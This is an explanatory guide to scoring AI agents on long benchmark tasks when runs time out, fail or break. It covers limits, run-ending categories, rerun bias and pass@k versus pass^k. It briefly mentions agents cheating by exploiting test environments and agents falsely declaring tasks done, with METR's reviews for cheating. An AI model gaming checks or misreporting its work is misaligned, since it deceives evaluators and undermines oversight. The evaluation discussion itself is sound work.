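# How to score AI agents when runs fail or time out on long tasks

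## Why an unfinished run is hard to score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands in a terminal, read and edit files, and choose its next step based on the results. Developers and outside evaluators compare agents by giving them the same set of tasks, called a task suite or benchmark, and counting how many each completes. Some suites now include tasks such as building a whole C compiler or a working copy of a chat service, and an agent can spend hours on a single attempt.

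Many of these long attempts end without a result. The agent may run out of time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for), it may give up, or a server may crash. The scorer still has to give the attempt a number for the leaderboard, and the choice of number can decide which agent comes first.

### Tasks, runs and limits

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the command-line suite Terminal-Bench, describes a task as a timed exam. The agent gets a written instruction and a container, which is a sealed-off virtual computer with the necessary software and files. The task's author holds back a known-correct solution. When the agent stops, an automatic check, usually a batch of test programs, inspects what it left behind. The task also limits how much processor power, memory and clock time the agent may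 use. A program called the harness passes the model's commands to the container and the output back to the model. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. It ends when the agent submits its work or stops, or when the harness stops it. The *limit* is the most time, tokens or money a run may use. A *timeout* is a run that the harness stopped at the limit while the agent was still working. An *unfinished run* is any run that ended without a submission, whether because of a timeout, the agent giving up or an equipment fault. A *wrong submission* is a run in which the agent declared the task done but the result failed the check.

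*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 large software projects. In one run that timed out, the task was to write a Java language server in Rust. A language server is the background program that gives a code editor pop-up documentation and similar help. The server had to handle 12 kinds of request over 1,007 real Java files and match the responses of an existing server, Eclipse JDT-LS, without calling that server or looking up its answers. The agent, the model GLM 5.1 in a harness called Terminus 2, had three hours but, like all agents in this suite, was not told its time limit. It was still revising its program when the harness cut it off. The check then ran on the files in the container. The unfinished server passed 42.8% of the main tests, with several of the 12 request types hardly implemented. Because a pass required every response to match, the run was recorded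 as a failure.

Desai (2026) described another run in *SWE-Marathon*, a conference talk about the same suite. The agent spent over nine hours rewriting the web framework Next.js. It began by reading the code. When it first ran the full set of tests, 0 of 325 passed, and it spent the next few hours repairing one subsystem after another. If the run had hit its limit just after that first test, it would have scored the same as a run that did nothing.

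### What a timeout records

The stop at three hours establishes one fact about the language server: in that run, GLM 5.1 needed more than three hours. It might have finished ten minutes later. It might have needed thirty hours, or gone round in circles for ever. (With 42.8% of the tests passing, ten more minutes looks unlikely, but that is a judgement about the files and owes nothing to the clock.)

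Let T be the time an agent would need to complete a task, and suppose the limit is 60 minutes. If the agent succeeds at minute 40, then T = 40, but if it times out, we know only that T > 60. Statisticians call this a *censored time*, which means a completion time known only to be longer than the time observed.

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. When a study closes while some patients are still alive, the doctors know only a minimum for how long those patients will live. Computer scientists met the same problem when they timed programs for hard search problems, which can run unacceptably long on some inputs. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) and *Bayes DistNet* (2020) both treat the time cap on a stopped run as a lower bound on its true runtime. Unlike a patient, who will eventually die, an agent may never finish, in which case T has no finite value.

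Some timeouts stop an agent that would have solved the task, and others stop one that would have failed anyway. Buchanan and colleagues found both kinds when they raised the time limit up to 32-fold for several agents. The agents solved more tasks as the limit rose. At the highest limits, few timeouts remained except among the small models, yet some tasks were still unsolved.

The files from an unfinished run give some indication of how much work remained. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 46 tasks subtask by subtask on a scale from 0 to 1. Timed-out runs averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so on average they were far from finished. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), runs that reached the five-hour cap averaged 20.7 out of 100, against 33.2 for the rest. Hard tasks take longer, which could explain some of the gap, but it persists within each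 of the suite's three difficulty tiers.

A run that times out may still have completed the task. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent leaves, and 11.8% of the timeouts that Buchanan and colleagues analysed passed because a correct solution was already in place while the agent was still working. A timed-out run may also contain an ordinary mistake. The labelling guide in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists signs of a timeout, such as a last message that breaks off before the action it introduces, and requires labellers to also record any bug in the partial work.

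Benchmarks treat unfinished runs differently. *Agents' Last Exam* follows Terminal-Bench in grading whatever work the agent has left. *PAST-Bench* (2026) scores a timeout as zero and does not rerun it. *TML-Bench* (2026) marks an overlong run as a timeout even if a submission file exists. An agent that saved a correct file one minute before the limit, and was still checking it when time ran out, could therefore earn full marks on Terminal-Bench and nothing on *PAST-Bench*.

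How much this matters depends on how many runs time out, which varies widely. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the suite, timeouts made up over half of the failed runs; the share was 68% in the Claude Code harness and 18% in Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues sorted 660 unresolved runs by cause and found that 518 had hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. Desai and colleagues attributed 165 of 526 failures to timeouts. In *Agents' Last Exam*, only 3.8% of all runs reached the cap.

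### Three questions inside one score

Leaderboard readers may want to know whether an agent finishes its tasks, how much time or money it uses, or how hard a task it can manage. A single score often mixes these, though an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Of the 17 models that Li and colleagues ran, Grok 4.20 had the shortest average run, at 69.5 minutes, but solved none of the 46 tasks. GPT-5.4 cost the most, about $26 a task, and solved one. Grok 4.5 solved the most, 13, at about $11 a task.

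A fixed time limit mixes speed with ability even when the published figure is a plain success rate, because a slow agent that would have succeeded is scored the same as one that cannot do the task. Buchanan and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-5.4, which scored about 20 percentage points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus 2 at the standard limit. Most of the gap disappeared with longer limits, so it had mainly reflected speed rather than ability. Li and colleagues concede that their rankings partly reflect time efficiency.

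It helps to report score, cost and time in separate columns. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a suite of 34 tasks with a 20-hour limit and five runs per task. Its leaderboard uses the mean score as the headline figure and lists average cost and clock time per task beside it. But a success rate doesn't show how hard the tasks were, and 30% on month-long projects may be worth more than 90% on small repairs.

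### Two clocks

The usual measure of a task's difficulty is human completion time, which is how long a skilled person needs to finish it. This is often confused with how long the agent's run lasts, but the agent's speed has no effect on human completion time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's time horizon as how long people take to complete tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR, the research nonprofit behind the measure, keeps a running list of results. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR does not publish the agents' times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the exact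 set-up. For most of the human times, it pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts.

An agent's time limit can be much shorter than the time a human expert would need for the same task. Agents in SWE-Marathon get 2 to 10 hours per task, while a human expert is estimated to need 40 to 400 hours. The agent that timed out after three hours on the language server was therefore attempting a task estimated to take an expert at least a working week.

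Headlines about time horizons can lead readers to mistake a horizon for the length of time a model ran. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs it had classed as cheating. METR considered neither figure robust, and neither measures how long the model ran.

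An agent's running time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty, because a run may be long either because the task is long or because the agent flounders. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and gives the example of a task that requires twenty operations but takes eighty because of repeated failures.

### Three agents, two orders

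An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. Agents A, B and C each attempt the same ten tasks once, with a limit of 60 minutes on the agent's own clock.

| Agent | Solved | Timeouts at 60 minutes | Wrong submissions | Success rate | Mean time on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, in 10 minutes each | 4 | 0 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| B | 8, in 45 minutes each | 2 | 0 | 80% | 45 minutes |
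| C | 7, in 20 minutes each | 0 | 3, at 15 minutes each | 70% | 20 minutes |

By success rate the order is B, C, A. By mean time on solved tasks it is A, C, B, the exact reverse.

The second order leaves out every failure. A worked for 300 minutes in all, but its ten-minute average excludes the 240 minutes it spent on four tasks it never solved. C's three wrong submissions are excluded too. An agent that solved one easy task in two minutes and timed out on the other nine would come first. The averages may also cover different tasks, so A's could be low only because it solved the six easiest.

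Entering 60 minutes for each timeout still makes the average too low, because the true time was longer than 60 minutes. According to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, most earlier work on program runtimes entered the time limit in this way. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) notes that filling in the limit and leaving out the timed-out runs both lead to a systematic underestimate.

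Success rate at least includes the failures, but it counts them all the same, even though A's timeouts gave its user no answer and C gave its user three wrong results labelled as finished. It also doesn't reflect that B needed 45 minutes where A needed ten.

To rank A, B and C, a scorer therefore has to make several choices. Before any run starts, the scorer has to set the time limit and decide how to record the way each run ends. With a limit of 40 minutes, B would have solved nothing. To calculate the success rate, the scorer has to decide which runs count, how often to repeat each task, and whether a server that passes 42.8% of its tests gets any credit. If speed matters, the scorer can add a time penalty for failed runs or use the censored times to estimate how long the agents would have needed. To state results in human time, the scorer has to decide how failed runs count toward the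 time horizon. Because C submitted wrong solutions, the scorer also has to decide whether false claims of success should be penalized more than submitting nothing, and whether cheating and risky actions should be too. Finally, the scorer has to check whether ten tasks with one run each are enough to support the ranking.

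## Setting limits and recording how each run ended

A stuck agent can keep spending money until the harness stops it, so the scorer has to set a limit before the first run. The limit can be on clock time, tokens, steps or money, and an agent that does well under one kind of limit may do badly under another.

### What to cap

Clock time matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it depends partly on how quickly the model's provider responds. An agent can time out on a busy afternoon on a task it would finish at night, which is partly why METR doesn't publish agents' times. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the provider's response times did, though Anthropic had not measured this formally. In the three-agent example, if B spends nearly all of its 45 minutes per solved task waiting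 for the model's output, a provider twice as fast would cut B's time to about 23 minutes with no change to the model.

*Setting Limits*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) evaluation software, Inspect, describes a partial remedy. Inspect can cap a run's *working time*, which is clock time minus time spent waiting, such as for a free connection, a retry after a failed request, or a person to approve a command. Working time still includes the time a slow provider takes to complete a successful request. It also leaves out some work done during waits, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. AISI therefore advises setting a clock limit as well, and its example allows 10 minutes of work within 30 minutes of clock time.

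A token limit is fairer than a time limit to an agent on a slow server, because server speed doesn't change how many tokens the agent uses. Token counts are still hard to compare between agents. Providers split text into tokens differently, and an agent re-reads much of its conversation at every step, so the total depends heavily on how the scorer counts repeated text. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an output token as two new input tokens, and an input token that the provider has stored from an earlier step as a tenth of a new one. It limits each run to 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) publishes token counts for some agents but does not treat them as a normalised measure of computation.

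A token limit also doesn't stop a command that hangs. Inspect checks the token count when it calls the model, so an agent could wait for hours on a stalled program without using any tokens. AISI's examples give each shell command a timeout of two or three minutes.

Step limits are simple to apply, but steps vary in size. In Inspect, a *turn* is one reply from the model, while *messages* also include tool output. An agent uses one turn if it issues five commands in a single reply, but five turns if it issues them one at a time.

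A spending cap suits a buyer choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one, since the cheap model can do more work for the same money. Scores measured under a spending cap go out of date quickly, because a price cut lets the same agent do more under the same cap.

For a general ranking, the best main limit is on weighted tokens, with a generous clock limit as a backup. If the people who will use the agent have a real deadline and will use the same provider, clock time is the better main limit. Either way, the record should show which limit ended the run.

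### How the limit can change the order

In the three-agent example, each agent can come first. The table assumes that the agents work in the same way whatever the limit.

| Limit | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 60% | 0% | 0% | A |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 0% | 70% | C |
| 60 minutes | 60% | 80% | 70% | B |

The time limit affects how runs end as well as how many succeed. With a 12-minute limit, C has no wrong submissions because the harness stops it before minute 15, when it would have made them. Those runs count as timeouts, so C looks slow rather than careless. Raising the limit above 60 minutes could turn some of A's and B's timeouts into successes, but it wouldn't change C's results, because all ten of its runs ended before the 60-minute limit.

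The scorer can fill in the 12- and 30-minute rows from the logs of the 60-minute runs, by noting what each agent had finished by those times. The scorer can't tell from a log what would have happened after the harness stopped the run. Running each agent once with a high limit and using the log to score the lower limits therefore takes less compute than a separate run for each limit.

Researchers have reported results at several time budgets since at least 2024, when RE-Bench, a suite of machine-learning research tasks, compared human experts with agents at 2, 8 and 32 hours. *Accelerate Bench* gives RE-Bench's budgets as up to eight hours, and *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) describes the agents' scores as best-of-k, meaning that only the best of k attempts counts. The 32-hour budget is thus a set of shorter attempts, and results at that budget are weak evidence about 32 hours of continuous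 work. Kwa and colleagues report that the experts had a fixed eight hours, instructions to score as high as possible, and access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

An agent's results depend on how its token budget is split between sessions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Every system kept improving across this range. Making ten times as many fresh attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger set beats the best of the smaller one ten times out of eleven. Past a point that varied with the system and the task, continuing one long session gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so several shorter sessions were a better use of additional tokens.

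AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* has the most detailed recent evidence on budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models from before and during November 2025 much larger budgets than usual, with 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both older and newer models solved more tasks, and the newer ones gained the most. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60.

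AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the comparison to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Increasing the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. In healthcare, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI attributes this to the agents having little way of checking their own work. On cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised the best models' time horizon, measured in human time at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

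These shifts occur because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run on a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

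Much of this evidence concerns hacking tasks, where an agent can test whether an exploit works. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models and found no plateau, also covers only hacking tasks. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested the ability to judge scientific ideas at limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Claude models gained most from the higher limits, Gemini models started strong and gained less, and GPT models tended to level off earlier. A higher limit therefore also helped some agents more than others on this task, but these results fall well short of showing that it reverses their order.

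### How high to set it

One approach is to keep raising the limit until the scores stop changing. Anthropic did this for memory and processor allowances, running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model at six settings. These ranged from killing a container as soon as it exceeded the task's stated allowance to having no cap at all.

As the limit rose to three times the stated allowance, the share of tasks that failed from equipment errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate didn't change by more than the noise, because most of the runs that had hit those errors would have failed anyway. Above that point, the success rate rose almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The benchmark had become easier because agents could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. Between the strictest and loosest settings, the success rate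 rose by 6 points. Anthropic recommends a ceiling that leaves room for brief spikes in use but doesn't noticeably raise the score.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed this method when it reset its time, processor and memory allowances. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never time out, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so agents with the same time limit can differ threefold in token use.

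Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the limit rises, this cost should first fall because more runs succeed, then rise because the extra money goes to hopeless runs. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point. This works well for setting one agent's limit but poorly for setting a limit shared by several agents. For example, A's running time per success is lowest with a ten-minute limit, at which B and C solve nothing, while B's is lowest with a 45-minute limit. A ranking should use a limit at which few of the agents are still making progress, and the scores at lower limits should be published alongside it.

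### Whether to tell the agent

SWE-Marathon does not tell agents their time limit, while *Agent in a Bottle* lets them check their remaining time and tokens at any point. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gives the model brief advice on how to use tools as its budget shrinks, then shows it the used and remaining budget at every step.

An agent that doesn't know its limit can't plan for it, so some of its timeouts happen because it lacks this information. A contractor would normally know the deadline and save a working version before time ran out.

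But telling the agent its limit also tests how well it judges the budget it needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget needs at each step, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's strength and its skill at this was only about 0.35. Telling the agent its limit also makes the logs harder to reuse. An agent that knows it has 60 minutes may spend the first 30 reading, so its log is poor evidence of how it would have handled a 30-minute limit.

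If the score is meant to predict how an agent will do at work, the scorer should tell the agent its limit, since an employer would. If the scorer wants to plot how scores change across many budgets, setting a high limit without telling the agent gives cleaner data.

### How each run ended

The scorer needs a record of how each run ended and why, not just whether it passed, because the cause determines whether the run is evidence about the agent. The following rules work for most test suites.

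| Ending | Cause | Does the run count? | Rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | The work passes the check within the limit | Yes, as a success | No |
| Wrong submission | The agent declares the task done and the check fails | Yes, as a failure | No |
| Gave up | The agent stops without submitting, or overruns the model's own text limits | Yes, as a failure | No |
| Timeout | The agent is still working at the limit | Yes, under a grading rule fixed beforehand | No |
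| Out of memory | The agent's programs exceed the allowance | Yes, as a failure | Only if the harness enforced the allowance wrongly |
| Refusal | The model declines, or the provider's safety filter stops it | Yes, as a failure, with a second score that leaves such runs out | No |
| Equipment fault | A server, network or provider fails | No | Yes, under a rule fixed beforehand |
| Broken task | The instructions, files or check are faulty | No, for any agent | Yes, for every agent after the repair |
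| Cheating | The agent exploits the test environment or uses a forbidden method | Yes, with a flag | No |

Some of these rows are easy to confuse. An out-of-memory crash is the agent's failure if the agent chose a wasteful method under a clearly stated memory limit. It is an equipment failure if the harness killed the container over a momentary spike that the suite was meant to permit. The scorer can tell these cases apart only if the harness logs memory use.

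Refusals are harder to score. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of 32 scientific programs because it classed the sessions as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues counted the three runs as zeros, which gives the model 59.4%, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. The provider's own coding tool would normally have passed the flagged requests to another Claude model, but the evaluators' set-up prevented this. When Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for the three stopped runs, the score was 65.2%.

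A customer who needs those three programs gets nothing from a refusal, so zero is a fair score for the system as tested. It is a poor estimate of what the model can do, and of what a customer with the fallback switched on would get. Publishing scores both with and without the fallback takes little extra effort. Liu and colleagues note that Vals AI has published results both ways, while Artificial Analysis scores a run completed by a fallback model like any other.

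When a task is broken, any repair or exclusion has to apply to every agent. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation 0.958). Dropping a task only for the agents that reported a problem or crashed would have carried a much greater risk of distorting the ranking.

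Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to show what evaluators need to do after a change. If the maintainers change the instructions, files or resources, evaluators must rerun the agents. If they correct only the check, evaluators can regrade the saved work. If they change only the documentation, the old results remain valid.

### Accelerate Bench's run accounting

In *Accelerate Bench*, agents try to make scientific programs run faster without changing what they compute. A correct program scores the fraction of running time it saves, so one that runs twice as fast scores 0.5. The agent has eight hours for each run.

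In version 1.1 of the suite, who or what caused a run to end determines whether it is scored or replaced. Liu and colleagues score runs that end in wrong output, memory failures, overruns of the model's text limits, or timeouts. After a timeout, the check still runs and its result counts. If a cloud job disappears, a container fails to build, or the provider's service still fails after repeated requests, they leave the run unscored and replace it with a new one. They decide on the replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is. They also plan to release every run, including the failed and replaced ones, so that outsiders can check how the runs were classified.

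In version 1.0, the eight agents with three runs per task had 768 scored runs and 427 unscored ones. Of the unscored runs, 215 were due to failures of the provider's service and 108 were cancelled jobs. Another 65 were valid but left out because only the three most recent runs counted. That choice depended on completion times, never on scores. Because more than a third of all runs were set aside, even a small bias in choosing which runs to score could have changed the results.

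Version 1.0 also let evaluators continue an interrupted run. The new run kept the old conversation but got a full eight hours instead of the time that remained, so an agent whose provider failed in the seventh hour could work for almost fifteen hours in total. This was uncommon. An earlier set of 842 runs included 91 continuations, and 10 of them exceeded eight hours when combined with the runs they continued. The median combined time was 2.92 hours. However, continuations were unevenly spread across agents. Kimi K3's scored run was a continuation on 16 of the 32 tasks, while most other agents in the single-run group had none.

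A stricter rule would carry over the remaining allowance. If a server fails at minute 40 of a 60-minute run and the harness has saved the agent's files and conversation, the agent should resume with 20 minutes left. If nothing survives, it has to start over with the full 60.

### How METR runs its tasks

METR uses a small development set of tasks to choose a harness for the model and fix spurious failures before moving to the larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from tuning the harness to the test tasks.

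METR launches six independent runs per task on the test set, about 1,000 in total, each with a token limit and a time limit. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the one day it would take in theory, because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and METR has to restart runs.

After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that often ran out would otherwise look weaker than it is, which is the problem AISI describes. But raising the limit means that older models measured under the lower one are no longer comparable, at least on the long tasks. It is safest to rerun the older models too, or to show the new model's results at both limits.

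METR also checks runs for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before any score changes. Human review is slow, but it catches automatic labeling mistakes before they affect the results.

### When reruns favour an agent

A rerun gives an agent another chance. If the decision to rerun depends on the result, the score goes up even when the agent is no better.

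In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Someone who repeats a disappointing evaluation and keeps the better result can gain that much from luck.

The bias can also be less obvious. Suppose a scorer treats timeouts as equipment trouble and reruns each one once, and half of the reruns succeed. On average, A gains two successes from its four timeouts, B gains one, and C gains none, which changes the ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. C falls behind A because the scorer reran A's timeouts but not C's wrong submissions, even though both were failures.

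A rule for handling genuine faults can cause problems even when it is applied honestly. AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger. Automatic retries give those inputs more attempts than the rest, and so more chances of success. AISI advises comparing the results of retried runs with those of the other runs. It also describes runs that hang, bring down the evaluation, and hang again at every restart. A run that fails the same way each time probably isn't failing by chance, and Inspect lets the evaluator close it as an error. A safeguard can block this when too many runs are affected, since that would suggest a provider outage.

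Long runs give the equipment more time to fail. If each minute carried a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run, a 10-minute run would avoid a fault about 90% of the time, a 45-minute run 64%, and a 60-minute run 55%. Real systems have far lower fault rates, but this one makes the effect easy to see. The success rates then depend on how the scorer counts the broken runs.

| Treatment of broken runs | A | B | C |
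|---|---|---|---|
| No faults occur | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 54% | 51% | 57% |
| Leave them out | 71% | 82% | 69% |

Counting broken runs as failures puts agent B last, because its runs that would have succeeded take the longest and so break most often. Leaving broken runs out helps agent A, because its failing runs are longer than its successful ones and so are more likely to break and be excluded.

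Replacing each broken run until one reaches a normal end gives the true figures for tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, but it can distort them for tasks the agent solves only some of the time. For example, an agent might solve a task in ten minutes half the time and otherwise work until the 60-minute limit. The successful runs are less likely to break because they are shorter, so about 62% of the runs that reach a normal end are successes, although the agent's true rate is 50%.

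Resuming an interrupted run from a saved state with its remaining allowance avoids most of this bias, because the run stays in the record. When that is impossible, the scorer should publish the number of faults for each agent and how far into the run each fault occurred. If one agent lost many more long runs to faults than the others did, its success rate needs to be corrected, for instance with methods for censored times, or measured again in new runs on more reliable equipment.

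## Success rates, repeated runs and credit for partial work

The success rate is the number of runs that passed the check within the limit, divided by the total number of runs counted. Two scorers can agree on which runs passed and still publish different rates if they count different runs in the total.

### Which runs to divide by

A scorer can divide the number of successes by all runs, valid runs, or submitted runs. Valid runs exclude those affected by equipment faults or broken tasks. In the three-agent example, no equipment failed, so all ten of each agent's runs are valid.

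| Agent | Valid runs | Submitted | Passed | Rate over valid runs | Rate over submitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |

Dividing by submissions moves A from last place to a tie for first and puts C last. It also lets any agent score 100% by submitting one easy task and working until the limit on the other nine, because tasks it never submits don't count against it.

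The success rate over submitted runs is still worth publishing, because it helps users judge how far to trust an agent that declares a task done. A and B were right in every run they submitted, and C was right in 70% of them. Multiplying the share of runs submitted by this rate gives the ordinary success rate, which is 60% × 100% = 60% for A, 80% × 100% = 80% for B and 100% × 70% = 70% for C.

In suites that grade timed-out work, passes and submissions have to be counted over the same runs. If one of A's four timed-out runs had left a correct solution, A would have seven passes from six submissions, or 117%. Valid runs are therefore the safer denominator for a headline figure.

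A missing grade should be handled differently from a zero. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents on tasks that take hours. If the grader finds a run's work worthless, the run gets a zero. If the grader crashes, the run has no score, and the system tries to grade the saved files again. If a run uses up its whole time budget before it gets a valid grade, the system drops it from the training data. In one test, 6.25% of runs hit the harness's timeout but still received a grade, while 0.87% used up the whole budget and were dropped.

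That rule makes sense for training, where a false zero would teach the model the wrong lesson. On a leaderboard, it would remove some of an agent's longest runs, which fail more often than short ones. The system also gives a zero when a container image fails to download, which on a leaderboard would lower the agent's score because of an equipment fault.

When some tasks have more valid runs than others, the scorer should average within each task first and then across tasks. Suppose an agent has six valid runs on an easy task and passes them all, but only two on a hard task and fails both. Pooling the runs gives a success rate of 75%, while averaging within each task first gives 50%.

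Changing the task list also changes the rate. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks as saturated, meaning that every current model in every family considered had solved them in all five runs. If the scorer dropped two of the ten tasks, both of which A, B and C had solved, the agents' rates would fall from 60%, 80% and 70% to 50%, 75% and 62.5%, even though their ability had not changed.

### Running each task several times

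Passing a task once doesn't show whether an agent would pass it again. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only a one-attempt success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

Two measures make use of repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues credit it to a 2021 paper by Chen. *pass^k* is the chance that all k runs succeed, and comes from Yao and colleagues, who built the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. If an agent has made n runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

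pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula is 1 minus the share of groups of k runs that contain no success. The second is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

If an agent succeeded in three of six runs and k = 2, there are 15 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in three pairs, both failed in three, and only one succeeded in the other nine. So pass@2 is 12/15, or 0.8, and pass^2 is 3/15, or 0.2.

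Some evaluators use a shorter formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, which appears in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). It gives 0.25 for the same six runs, but its results are too high on average because it treats the observed success rate as the true rate. If the true rate is 50% and a scorer repeats the six-run evaluation many times, the short formula averages 0.29, while the formula that counts pairs averages the correct 0.25. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching result for pass@k, that averaging over all groups of k observed runs gives the right answer in expectation.

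The error can be large when k is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, using a "plug-in" estimate, which treats the observed success rate as the true one. But GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks (8.7%). The short formula still gives 36% credit for a task the agent solved 19 times out of 20, and such tasks would account for the difference.

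An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. An agent whose true success rate is 80% would succeed in eight runs in a row about 17% of the time. Ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8, and k should stay well below the number of runs, n.

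The formulas also work only with counts of whole runs, not of test cases within a run. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each submit one program. The first program passes 4 of 10 tests and the second passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40%. Entering these test counts into the pass@5 formula gives 0.976 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second, but neither number estimates the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

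### Two agents with the same success rate

One agent might always solve the same five of ten tasks and never the other five, while another solves each of the ten half the time.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 75% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 25% |
| Two requests for randomly chosen tasks, both solved | 25% | 25% |

Scorers need several runs per task to distinguish agents that have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. The difference shows up if they calculate pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, for each task and then average the results across tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes the difference easy to see by sorting tasks into those an agent solved every time, sometimes and never.

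pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds at the *same* task k times in a row. If every request is different, both agents get through two in a row a quarter of the time (last row of the table), which the user can already calculate from the ordinary success rate. *AgentWorld*'s example of eight users therefore applies only if all eight want the same thing. So pass^k matters most for routine work such as rebooking flights, where an agent does one job over and over with nobody checking. An agent that succeeds at such a job 70% of the time completes three in a row only 34% of the time, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* points out.

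pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, or where a test suite can do it automatically. If nobody can tell which of 20 attempts worked, the user may as well pick one at random, and then the chance of getting a good one is just the success rate.

Choosing between pass@k and pass^k can change how agents rank. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. The pass^20 figures are all plug-in estimates, so they are probably somewhat high. Kimi-K3 looks useful to a programmer whose thorough test suite can identify a successful run, but unsuitable for a company that wants refunds handled overnight.

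### Several short tries or one long one

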